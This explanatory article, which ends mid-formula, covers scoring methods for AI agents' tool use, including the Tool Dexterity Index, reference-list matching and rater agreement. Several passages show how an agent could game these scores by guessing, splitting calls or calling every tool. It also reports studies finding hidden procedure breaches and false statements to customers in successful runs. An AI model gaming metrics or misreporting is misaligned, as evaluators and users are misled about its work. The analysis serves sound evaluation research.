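# Scoring how well AI agents use tools: heuristic rules, per-opportunity indices and their validity

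## What a tool-use score is made of

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, works on a task step by step. It can run other software, called tools, such as a web search, a calculator, a database or a program that opens files. A tool-use score is a number that rates how well the agent chose and used its tools. Developers use these scores to compare agents, find their faults and sometimes train them.

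Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. For scoring, the loop an agent runs matters more than the definition. In the version described in *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), the agent observes its surroundings, retrieves what it has stored about the task, proposes an action, checks the proposal, carries it out and repeats the loop using the result. The model proposes the actions, and the code around it, called the harness, runs them and feeds back the results. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a tool-use score reflects both.

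The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, gives every tool a unique name and a schema that describes the inputs it accepts. The model decides when to call the tool. A tool call is one request, with a tool name and arguments. A sample call on the Model Context Protocol blog in July 2026 names the tool `search` and passes it the query "otters". Some researchers count the request and its output together as the call, as *Eta Given Delta* (2026) does. Separating them helps scoring, because a sensible request can still return an error that the agent didn't cause. The trace is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results in a run.

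Suppose a user asks an agent, "What did the three receipts in trip.txt come to in euros?" Two of the receipts are in euros and one is in dollars. The agent has four tools: `read_file`, `search`, `convert_currency` and `calculator`. The evaluator's reference, or answer key, lists three calls, and the agent departs from it at the second step.

| Step | Reference | Agent's call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
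| 1 | `read_file` | `read_file`: trip.txt | €18.00, €42.50, $50.00 |
| 2 | `convert_currency` | `search`: dollar to euro exchange rate | $1 = €0.90 |
| 3 | `calculator` | `calculator`: 18.00 + 42.50 + 50.00 × 0.90 | 105.50 |

The agent answers €105.50, which is correct. One evaluator might call the search a mistake because a dedicated tool was available. Another might accept it because the agent found the right rate and used it properly. Whether the search counts as a mistake depends on the scoring rules, since the trace alone doesn't settle it.

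### Four choices

The designer of a tool-use score has to choose a unit to count, a reference to compare the run with, the number of points to add or subtract for each kind of event, and a denominator.

The unit scored can be a call, a task or an opportunity, meaning a point in a task at which the scorer holds that the agent had to decide about using a tool. Calls are easier to count than opportunities, which are a matter of judgement. In the receipts trace, for example, the agent may have faced another opportunity after the search, when it could have checked the rate against a second source. But counting only calls leaves out those the agent should have made and did not. If the agent had recalled an exchange rate from memory, there would be no call to mark down, even though it had missed an opportunity to use a tool. Scoring larger units also requires a rule for combining their parts. *UniToolCall*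 (2026) scores single calls and also whole conversations, for which it uses two rules. The strict rule gives a conversation zero if any call is flawed, while the flexible rule gives it the share of its calls that were correct. A conversation with nine correct calls and one flawed call therefore scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.9 under the flexible one.

References differ in kind as well as in strictness. An evaluator may write down the expected calls, the expected final state (such as a row in a database) or only the expected answer. Most tasks allow more than one sensible route, which is a problem for lists of calls, and researchers have tried several solutions. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses a language model as judge and presents the listed calls to it "as a reference solution, not as the only valid solution". *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding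 agents, merges at least five successful runs of the same task into one branching map, so that a new run can match any of the known routes. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) drops the expected route and checks only whether each call could execute when the agent made it: the tool exists, the arguments fit the schema, and the earlier steps have put the necessary data in place.

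Poor reference answers can make a benchmark's rankings unreliable. In the benchmark behind *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), many stored "answers" merely describe the task, such as "Event deleted". Ranking seven models against those references gave an order almost unrelated to the order from a program that validated the results (Kendall's tau was 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

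Scoring schemes convert judgments about tool use into points. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) instructs its judge to award one point for each condition that a call meets, including whether the agent should invoke the tool now and whether it picked an appropriate one. Other schemes also subtract points. The Tool Dexterity Index gives +1 for optimal use, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, so it relies on a judgment that misuse is twice as bad as neglect. Designers can instead fit the weights to data. For one of their scores, Sahoo and colleagues searched for the combination of weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278. Fitted weights are less arbitrary, but they inherit any flaws in the pass/fail verdicts.

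The choice of denominator often decides how agents compare. *FinTrace* (2026), a study of agents on financial tasks, computes a redundancy score as 1 minus the fraction of calls that are exact duplicates. An agent that makes one duplicate call scores 0.75 if it makes four calls in total and 0.95 if it makes twenty, even if the extra calls were unnecessary. A single study may use several denominators. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports attempted calls per task, but calls to non-existent tools as a fraction of attempted calls. An opportunity-normalised index divides the points by the number of opportunities, so every result depends on how the scorer counted opportunities.

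Rezaeian and colleagues show that two reasonable denominators can give very different scores. If 40 of 100 runs reach a fifth call, and 30 of those have no call that failed to execute, the share that survives to the fifth call is 0.30 when divided by all runs and 0.75 when divided by the runs that got that far. The lower figure counts short runs as failures, including those in which the agent finished its job in three calls. The higher figure excludes every run that ended before the fifth call, for whatever reason.

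### Scoring the result and scoring the route

An outcome score depends only on the end result, while a process score depends only on the calls the agent made. The outcome is separate from the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent announces "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Anthropic's engineers recommend that evaluators usually grade an agent's final result instead of the steps it took. They found that checking for a fixed sequence of calls made tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Outcome scores can also penalise unforeseen solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was scored as failing a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better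 than the expected solution.

The plainest reason to still want a process score is that tool calls take time and money, and some, such as a payment, are hard to reverse. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) note in *Beyond Task Completion* that an outcome score counts a success in 20 turns the same as a success in 3. When they tested three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, GPT-5 was the slowest, at roughly two minutes or more per task against 26 to 50 seconds for the other two, but it scored best at avoiding redundant and irrelevant calls. A process score meant to measure efficiency therefore has to specify which kind, such as time taken or unnecessary calls.

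Process scores also help with diagnosis. Rezaeian and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an unchecked plan and ran it on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling. It succeeded on 94% of the tasks, but every call was executable in only 47% of the runs, so at least 47% of runs succeeded despite a failed call. When a second component verified the plan beforehand, the share of fully executable runs rose to 94%. The method also records where the first failure occurred, which gives a developer a place to start. It can't detect pointless calls, because they execute as well as useful ones.

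An agent can also reach a right answer by luck. Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,136 coding runs whose final program passed its tests and classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes", because the agent had gone in circles, retried blindly, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, and some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by process quality instead of pass rate. "Lucky" is a strong word for what they measured, because a run gets the label when its process score falls below a cut-off taken from the pilot data, which does not establish that the agent would fail on a second attempt. The finding does show that passing runs can differ a great deal in process.

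Cao and colleagues report a much higher rate, with hidden breaches of procedure in between 27% and 78% of the successes τ-bench recorded, depending on the model and the type of task. Their count is broader because it includes false statements to the customer, and they used a language model to decide what counted as a breach. It is hard to tell from the range alone how many of these breaches involve tool calls in the narrow sense.

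### Validity, reliability and agreement

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Comparing the receipts run with its reference list could be an entirely valid measure of conformity to that list and still be a poor measure of judgement about tools. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) list several things to check, including whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, whether the score predicts later performance, and whether it correlates with tests of similar abilities but not with tests of other abilities. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching.

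Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is reliable even though it is wrong, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise argues that reliability is not enough for a benchmark. For agents, repeating the measurement can mean scoring the same trace again or running the agent again and scoring the new trace. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that the same agent frequently ended with different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. A score may therefore change because the agent behaved differently, even when the scoring is sound. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark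 Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

A verdict on a single run or call can be a false positive, which passes one that deserved to fail, or a false negative, which fails one that deserved to pass. False negatives can be numerous. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic's staff fixed such faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Because both changed, the grading errors do not account for the whole increase.

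To find wrong verdicts, researchers usually bring in a second rater, and then they need to know how much agreement is a lot. Two raters who label at random will still agree now and then. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through an example in which two obstetricians classify the same 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so observed agreement is 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. The same calculation applies when two people classify 20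 tool calls as "needed" or "not needed".

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters. Kappa varies widely in studies of tool-using agents. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports 0.21 to 0.72 between language-model judges and people, depending on the judge and the wording of its instructions. Sahoo and colleagues obtained 0.933 among seven annotators, but on the simpler question of whether the agent was exploring, editing, testing or organising its work at a given step. High agreement also doesn't show that a score is valid, because raters who follow the same mistaken rule will agree perfectly.

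Several kinds of evidence can help assess a tool-use score. Analyzing the formula, with or without simulated agents, can show how the score must change under stated assumptions, but not how often real agents meet those assumptions. Comparison with an answer key measures agreement with the key, so it is only as reliable as the key. Experiments that remove a tool or force its use come closest to establishing cause and effect, because they show whether the tool changed the result. Experts who audit traces can catch false verdicts, but they usually check small samples. Agreement studies and repeated runs test reliability. Training experiments show what agents learn when the score is their reward, which may be to use tools better or only to raise the score.

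## A score per opportunity: the Tool Dexterity Index and its simulated test

AlShikh and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, proposed the Tool Dexterity Index (TDI) in November 2025 as one of eleven measures of agent performance. The other ten cover such things as how often an agent reaches its goal, how long it takes and how often a person has to step in. The formula is:

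TDI = sum of tool-use points / number of opportunities to use a tool

| What happened at the opportunity | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent used the optimal tool correctly | +1 |
| The agent used the wrong tool | −1 |
| A better tool was available and the agent ignored it | −0.5 |
| The task required no tool and the agent used none | 0 |

Three domain experts independently write down the optimal sequence of tools for each task, and their agreement must reach a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.75. The Tool Dexterity Index (TDI) runs from −1 to +1. To compare agents, AlShikh and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, using (TDI + 1) / 2.

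The kappa requirement applies only to the experts' judgment of what the agent should have done. Someone still has to compare the trace with the experts' sequence and decide which row of the table each event belongs in, and the designers set no minimum agreement for that step. Fleiss' kappa also assumes that every rater sorts the same items into the same categories, but experts who each write a sequence may write different numbers of steps. If one expert lists three calls and another lists four, the team has to align the sequences before it can measure agreement, and the alignment method will affect the result.

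### Scoring the receipts run

In the receipts example, the agent departed from the reference only by using `search` in place of `convert_currency`. The other two calls earn +1 each, but the search fits two rows of the table, and the rubric has no rule for choosing between them. The search could count as misuse, which AlShikh and colleagues illustrate with the similar case of "using search when calculation needed", or as ignoring a better tool that was available. The TDI is (1 − 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.33, if the evaluator treats the search as misuse, and (1 − 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.50, if the evaluator treats it as ignoring a better tool.

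The choice also affects how agents rank against each other. Another agent might make no call at the second step and take an exchange rate from memory. It has clearly ignored a better tool, so it scores 0.50. An evaluator who counts the search as misuse therefore ranks the agent that looked up the current rate below the one that relied on memory, even if the remembered rate is years out of date.

The number of opportunities is open to dispute too. An evaluator might leave out the possible check of the rate against a second source, count it as an opportunity that required a tool, or count it as one that required none. Together with the two rulings on the search, this gives six ways to score the same trace:

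| Ruling on the search | No fourth opportunity | Fourth opportunity, tool ignored (−0.5) | Fourth opportunity, no tool required (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Ignored better tool | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The highest of these scores is four times the lowest, although the agent did exactly the same things.

### Why scores from different task sets don't compare

Rescaling the TDI to run from 0 to 1 makes the events easier to compare. Optimal use is worth 1, correctly using no tool is worth 0.5, ignoring a better tool is worth 0.25 and misuse is worth 0. The rescaled TDI is the average of these values across all opportunities. An agent that never calls a tool scores between 0.25, if every opportunity required one, and 0.5, if none did. A score of 0.5 could also come from an agent that used the optimal tool half the time and misused tools the other half, or from one that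 used the optimal tool a third of the time and ignored it otherwise.

Because restraint earns only half credit, even a faultless agent's TDI depends on how many of its opportunities require a tool. On the original scale, such an agent earns +1 at each opportunity that requires a tool and 0 at the rest, so its TDI equals p, the share that require one. If four out of ten opportunities require a tool, it scores 0.40. On a different set of ten, nine of which require a tool, an agent that uses seven of the nine optimally, misuses the other two and correctly leaves the tenth alone scores 0.50. The second agent scores higher despite its two errors because it had more opportunities to earn points.

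Dividing the TDI by p would give a faultless agent a score of 1 on any task set. The two agents would then score 1.00 and 0.56, in the right order. But this works only if everyone agrees on p, which may depend on the model as well as the tasks, since a strong model can do without a tool that a weaker one needs.

Another solution is to give full credit for not calling a tool when none is needed. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing but can also call tools, does this for whole tasks. Human reviewers sort the tasks into those where a tool helps and those where it doesn't. The benchmark's Tool Invocation Rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completed with a tool where one helps, or without a tool where it doesn't. A faultless agent scores 1 whatever the mix of tasks. However, the rate partly measures outcomes, so an agent that rightly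 calls a tool but later clicks the wrong button gets no credit for the task. MultiCAT-Bench, a tool-use benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe alongside the TDI, also counts a response as fully correct if the task required no call and the agent made none.

However, the TDI's score of 0 for correct restraint keeps inactive agents from looking skilled when tools are rarely required. If correct restraint earned +1, an agent that never called a tool would score 0.85 on a set where only one opportunity in ten required one. Under the actual rubric it scores −0.05. The drawback is that the maximum score varies between task sets, which full credit for restraint would prevent. Reporting separate results for opportunities that require a tool and those that don't avoids both problems, but no longer gives a single number.

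### When a call pays

The points also determine what an agent should do if it is trained or instructed to maximise its TDI. Suppose the opportunity requires a tool, and let q be the chance that the agent will pick the right one and use it correctly. A call then scores +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2q − 1. Making no call scores −0.5. The agent should therefore call a tool when 2q − 1 is greater than −0.5, that is, when q is above 1/4.

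An agent with fewer than four tools can raise its expected TDI by guessing instead of doing nothing, provided it fills in the inputs correctly. The agent in the receipts example has four tools, so picking one at random would average −0.5, the same score as doing nothing. With three tools, a random pick would average −0.33.

Researchers who study false answers from language models use similar arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) starts from a scheme in which a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty λ. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is one half for a penalty of 1 and nine tenths for a penalty of 9. The TDI also has a penalty of 1 for a wrong choice, but its threshold is one quarter because abstaining loses 0.5 when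 a tool is required.

Whether 1/4 is a sensible threshold depends on the tool. A mistaken web search wastes a few seconds, so an agent that is 30% sure might as well try it. Few people would want an agent to send a payment at 30% confidence, yet the TDI deducts one point for either mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers basing penalties on likely real-world harm but finds this impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It proposes instead that evaluators choose a confidence target and state it in the instructions. The same could be done for tool use, and it would at least make clear how cautious an agent should be. An evaluator who did this for the TDI would have to tell agents to act at 25% confidence, and might then reconsider the points.

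Agents often have to decide whether a task requires a tool at all, but the TDI rubric has no row for an agent that calls a tool when the task requires none. Evaluators who use the TDI have to make up a rule for this case. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a set of rubrics for language models that grade agents, does cover it. Its instructions for judging tool selection mention "unnecessary tool choices" as well as missed chances to use a better tool.

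Let n be the probability that the opportunity requires a tool, and suppose for now that the agent always picks the right tool when one is required. If a needless call counts as misuse, calling scores n − (1 − n), or 2n − 1, on average. Not calling scores −0.5n, so the agent does better by calling when n is above 0.4. If a needless call scores 0, calling scores n on average, which is always more than −0.5n, so the agent should call a tool at every opportunity, however small the chance that it needs one.

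The two uncertainties can be combined. If a needless call costs c points and q is again the chance of using the right tool correctly when one is required, calling pays when

n > c / (c + 2q − 0.5)

provided that q is above 1/4. The table gives the resulting thresholds.

| Chance of using the right tool correctly (q) | Needless call costs 1 | Needless call costs 0.5 | Needless call costs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
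| 100% | 40% | 25% | always call |
| 75% | 50% | 33% | always call |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | always call |

Two evaluators could both follow the published rubric but fill the gap differently, so that an agent that checks everything would score well with one and badly with the other.

An evaluator might also leave needless calls out of the count, reasoning that there was no opportunity to use a tool. This is the most generous rule. An agent with five optimal uses and five correct decisions to use no tool scores 5 / 10, or 0.50. If it had instead made five needless calls, which the evaluator would leave out of both the points and the denominator, it would have scored 5 / 5, or 1.00.

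### How the points can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, two agents face the same ten opportunities, all of which require a tool. Agent A uses the optimal tool six times, misuses a tool twice and ignores a better tool twice. Agent B uses the optimal tool five times and ignores it five times.

| | Optimal | Misused | Ignored | TDI | TDI if ignoring costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
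| Agent A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Agent B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Agent A leads under the published points, but agent B leads if the penalty for ignoring a tool is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The order changes when that penalty falls below 1/3, or when it stays at 0.5 and the penalty for misuse rises above 1.25. Neither threshold is extreme. A bank whose agents can move money might well consider misuse more than twice as bad as ignoring a tool, while a research team whose agents only read documents might consider it less bad.

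Some rankings stay the same under any reasonable choice of points. If agent A had at least as many optimal uses as agent B and no more misuses, it would never rank lower, as long as misuse scores no higher than ignoring. In the example, agent A has more of both, so the ranking depends on how the two are weighted. AlShikh and colleagues prescribe no weights for combining their framework's eleven measures into one score, because different uses may require different weightings, and they recommend determining the weights empirically. The same reasoning applies to the three non-zero values inside the TDI. If an evaluator publishes the counts along with the index, readers can apply their own values.

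Chance can also reverse a close ranking. Suppose the two agents' counts reflect their true long-run rates, and each agent is tested on separate, independent opportunities. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.15 divided by the square root of the number of opportunities per agent. With 100 opportunities each, the standard error is 0.115, more than twice the gap of 0.05. Each agent would need about 2,100 opportunities for the gap to be twice its standard error. Testing both agents on the same opportunities would usually reduce this number. Drawing many opportunities from the same few tasks would increase it, because decisions within a task tend to go right or wrong together.

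### Who decides what counts as an opportunity

The denominator of the TDI depends on a list of opportunities that nobody can read directly off the trace. The experts write down the optimal sequence of tools, and each tool in it counts as an opportunity. But the rubric also gives 0 points for opportunities where no tool was required. These don't appear in the sequence, so someone has to find them and decide how many there are.

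A more careful evaluator will tend to give the same performance a lower score. In the receipts task, the agent arguably also had to decide whether to use a tool when it worked out which amounts were in dollars and when it rounded the total. A faultless agent scores 3 / 3 = 1 if the evaluator counts only the three calls in the reference, 3 / 5 = 0.60 if the evaluator adds those two decisions, and 3 / 10 = 0.30 if the evaluator finds seven such decisions instead of two.

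Judging that the agent ignored a better tool is harder still, because it depends on a call the agent didn't make. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images and text, considers a call worthwhile only if the information it returns is expected to improve the result enough to justify the resources the call uses. It also points out that this is hard to check, because a run shows the result with the proposed call or without it, but not both. An expert who marks `convert_currency` as the better tool is predicting that it would have worked at least as well as the search. That prediction is probably right for a currency converter, but it is much less certain for a choice between two databases with overlapping contents, where the expert may not know what either would have returned.

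Evaluators can rely less on expert opinion by looking at what successful agents do. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) runs several agents on each task and counts a tool as critical if every successful run used it. If one agent finished the receipts task with `search` and another with `convert_currency`, neither tool would be critical, and the disputed step would no longer count. Only `read_file` and `calculator` would remain, assuming both agents used them.

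This is cheaper than hiring three experts per task, and it accepts any route that works. But it has its own biases, because the result depends on how many agents the evaluator runs and how varied they are. Adding another successful agent can only shorten the list, and if all the agents habitually use a calculator for trivial sums, the calculator will look essential. The method also yields a set of tools but not when or how often to use each one, so it can't supply the full list of opportunities that the TDI requires.

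A different approach is to define opportunities more narrowly. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), which studies whether agents learn how their tools behave before using them, starts with specific conditions for using a tool that its annotation protocol lays down in advance. An opportunity is then a point in a task where one of those conditions applies. The study separates three kinds of failure and gives each its own denominator:

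- the agent had access to the tool's interface or documentation but never investigated the condition;
- it investigated but obtained no usable evidence;
- it had the evidence and an opportunity to apply it, but didn't use the tool correctly.

Under the TDI, all three could score the same −0.5 for an ignored tool. A developer would want to know which one occurred, because an agent that never reads the documentation needs a different fix from one that reads it and then forgets. But the separate rates don't establish what caused the failure. As the study notes, an agent can act correctly without having received the evidence, so the rate of failures to apply it doesn't measure how much the evidence helped.

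### Pooling opportunities or averaging tasks

As written, the TDI formula pools all opportunities: it adds up the points from every task and divides once. A task with eighteen opportunities then counts nine times as much as a task with two. The alternative is to compute a TDI for each task and average the results, so that every task counts equally. The two methods can rank agents in opposite orders, as in this example with one short task and one long one, all of whose opportunities require a tool:

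| | Short task (2 opportunities) | Long task (18 opportunities) | Pooled TDI | Average of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 2 optimal: 1.00 | 9 optimal, 9 ignored: 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Agent D | 2 ignored: −0.50 | 14 optimal, 4 ignored: 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Agent D makes better decisions overall, but agent C does better on the typical task. The pooled score counts every decision equally, which suits estimating how many bad decisions to expect in a month. The average of the task scores is closer to what a user experiences because it gives each task the same weight, however many decisions the task involves.

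Both methods are common. Xu pools, defining tool-selection accuracy as correct selections divided by total steps across all tasks, while several of the MultiCAT-Bench measures in Lassiter and Bent's survey average a fraction computed for each task. AlShikh and colleagues use both methods. They compute their Autonomy Index, which falls as people intervene more often, for each task and then average the results with weights of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for simple, medium and complex tasks, but they apply no such weights to the TDI.

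Pooling also lets an agent change its own denominator if the evaluator takes opportunities from the trace instead of fixing them beforehand. Suppose the receipts agent scores 0.33 because its search counted as misuse, and another version of the same agent splits the arithmetic into seven calculator calls instead of one. If each calculator call counts as optimal use, the total is 8 − 1 = 7 points over nine opportunities, or 0.78. The six extra easy calls raise the score even though the agent still makes the same mistake. Fixing the opportunities before the run prevents this, although the evaluator then needs a rule for agents that take a route the experts didn't foresee.

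### The simulated test

AlShikh and colleagues tested their framework on 3,000 records of tasks in healthcare, finance, marketing, law and customer service. Each record belongs to one of four types of agent. A chain-of-thought agent writes out its reasoning step by step, a ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting, a tool-augmented agent relies heavily on tools, and a hybrid agent combines these approaches. The rescaled TDI came out as follows, with the equivalent on the original scale alongside:

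| Agent type | Rescaled TDI | TDI on the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-augmented | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Hybrid | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| ReAct | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.54 | 0.09 |

No agent performed any of the tasks behind this ranking, which plausibly puts the agent built around tools at the top and the agent built around reasoning at the bottom. A program generated the records by drawing random numbers from distributions the designers had chosen for each type of agent and adjusting them for the difficulty of each field. The results roughly match what the designers put in. For ReAct, for instance, they set the average goal completion rate at 82%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the average time at 180 seconds. In the results, ReAct's completion rate averages just under 80% across the five fields.

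The TDI results have the same weakness. There were no traces to score, so nobody had to decide whether a search was a misuse, count the opportunities or deal with a needless call. No experts wrote down optimal sequences, so the kappa requirement of 0.75 also went untested. The published settings for the ReAct agent cover goal completion, autonomy, time and efficiency but not tool use, so readers can't tell how the agent's TDI of 0.58 was obtained.

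Even if the scores came from real agents, they would be hard to interpret without more detail. A rescaled TDI of 0.69 could come from a faultless agent on tasks where 38% of the opportunities require a tool, or from an agent that picks the wrong tool 31% of the time on tasks where every opportunity requires one.

The paper also reports that the TDI correlates with goal completion (0.54), recovery from errors in multi-step tasks (0.62) and autonomy (0.19). Its correlation with the resources spent per successful task is −0.62, so agents with higher TDI scores tended to use fewer resources. Because the data are generated, these correlations are products of the program. If the designers gave some agent types higher values on both the TDI and goal completion, the two will correlate whether or not good tool use helps real agents finish their tasks. In data from real agents, a correlation of 0.54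 would be modest but useful evidence that the index measures something relevant to success, since a straight-line prediction from the TDI would account for about 29% of the variation in goal completion.

Significance tests don't strengthen the results either. For goal completion, the paper reports a difference between agent types with a p-value below 0.0001, which would ordinarily mean that chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. But the designers already knew that the types differed, because they had set them to differ. When the preset averages differ, anyone can make the p-value as small as they like by simulating more records.

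Simulation can be useful for evaluating agents. In τ-bench, for example, a real agent deals with simulated customers, so the mistakes are the agent's own. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, accepts simulation as an extension of evaluation only when it provides evidence about real-world performance. A test that simulates the agent itself provides no such evidence, because the agent's behaviour is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

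Simulated agents can still help find faults in a formula. The designers could have created agents of known skill and checked whether the TDI ranked them correctly. They could have given two equally skilled agents task sets with different shares of tool-requiring opportunities, which would have exposed the problem with comparing scores across sets. They could also have simulated experts who disagree as much as a kappa of 0.75 allows and measured how often the ranking changed. These tests would show how the index behaves under stated assumptions, but not whether it picks out agents that use tools well.

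AlShikh and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list the synthetic data first among their study's limitations and call validation with actual agents and human evaluators essential. They add that they simulated the human judgements too, and that real evaluators may have different biases and vary in different ways. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they present the simulation as demonstrating the framework's "efficacy". In a section of practical advice, they also recommend tool-augmented agents to organisations that care most about speed and cost, with only the generated records as support.

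### Use since publication

The designers asked for validation, but as of early December 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web had found no published study that applies the TDI to real agents. Companies may use it internally without publishing the results. Its point system can also be applied to data from experiments that withhold a tool.

The same searches find one work that cites the index, Lassiter and Bent's compendium of September 2026. It lists the TDI twice, once among measures of how an agent interacts with its surroundings and once among measures of how it carries out its goals. Both entries give the formula and the three non-zero point values but omit the 0 for correctly using no tool, the required agreement between experts and the fact that the only test used simulated agents.

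Because of the missing 0, two teams could report different Tool Dexterity Index scores for the same faultless agent. A team working from the compendium might reasonably count only moments that require a tool as opportunities, and the agent would score 1. A team working from the original paper would also count moments that require no tool, and if those made up half the opportunities, the agent would score 0.50.

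## Scores that compare an agent's calls with a reference list

If the evaluator writes down the expected calls beforehand, a program can score tool use by comparing the agent's calls with this reference list and counting the matches. Nobody has to judge whether a call was "optimal" or a "misuse". The method costs little to run and always gives the same trace the same score. But the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a match, and the receipts run scores 0, 1/3 or 2/3 depending on that decision.

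### Matching tool names

The simplest rules compare only the names of the tools. In the receipts run, the agent called `search` where the reference has `convert_currency`.

An exact-match rule gives 1 if the agent made the same calls as the reference list in the same order and 0 otherwise, so this run scores 0. Commercial test kits offer a looser all-or-nothing rule. Galtea's *Tool Correctness*, for example, ignores order and repeated calls, and gives 1 if the agent used every expected tool and no others. The run still scores 0 because the agent used an unlisted tool and left out a listed one.

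Other rules give partial credit:

precision = matched calls / calls the agent made

recall = matched calls / calls in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two of the agent's three calls match two of the three in the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other.

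None of these three scores depends on the order of the calls. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 53 geographic analysis tasks, adds two that do. The in-order score divides the length of the longest series of reference calls that the agent made in the right order, allowing other calls in between, by the length of the reference. The receipts run scores 2/3. The prefix score counts matching calls from the start of the run to the first difference, which gives the receipts run 1/3. Yu and colleagues call the prefix score "exact match", so their exact-match figures can't be compared with those from benchmarks where exact match is all or nothing.

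The table adds three more runs of the same task. In the second run, the agent makes a needless search before the three expected calls. In the third, it reads the file and does the rest without tools, using an exchange rate it happens to remember correctly. In the fourth, it adds the dollars to the euros and then converts the total, which gives a wrong answer.

| Calls | Precision | Recall | F1 | In order | Prefix | Exact match | All-or-nothing | Outcome |
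|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, search, calculate | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| search, read, convert, calculate | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| read | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| read, calculate, convert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only run with a wrong answer has the best F1 and is the only one that passes the all-or-nothing rule. The example is contrived, but any rule that ignores order can't detect steps taken in the wrong order.

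The rules also differ in how they count repeated calls. Yu and colleagues define precision over the set of tools the agent used, while *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in several everyday fields, counts every repeated call. An agent that reads the same file five times, converts the dollars and adds up the total makes seven calls, three of which match the reference list. Its precision is 1 by the first method and 0.43 by the second.

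### Trading precision against recall

Needless calls lower precision, and missed calls lower recall. An agent can raise its precision by making only the calls it is surest of, though this lowers its recall, or it can raise its recall by calling every tool. An agent that called all four tools in the receipts example would have a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86, compared with an F1 of 0.67 for the agent that made three sensible calls.

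F1 limits this kind of guessing but doesn't prevent it. If m is the number of matched calls, a the number of calls the agent made and r the number in the reference, F1 equals 2m / (a + r). An extra call with probability q of matching then raises the expected F1 whenever

q > m / (a + r)

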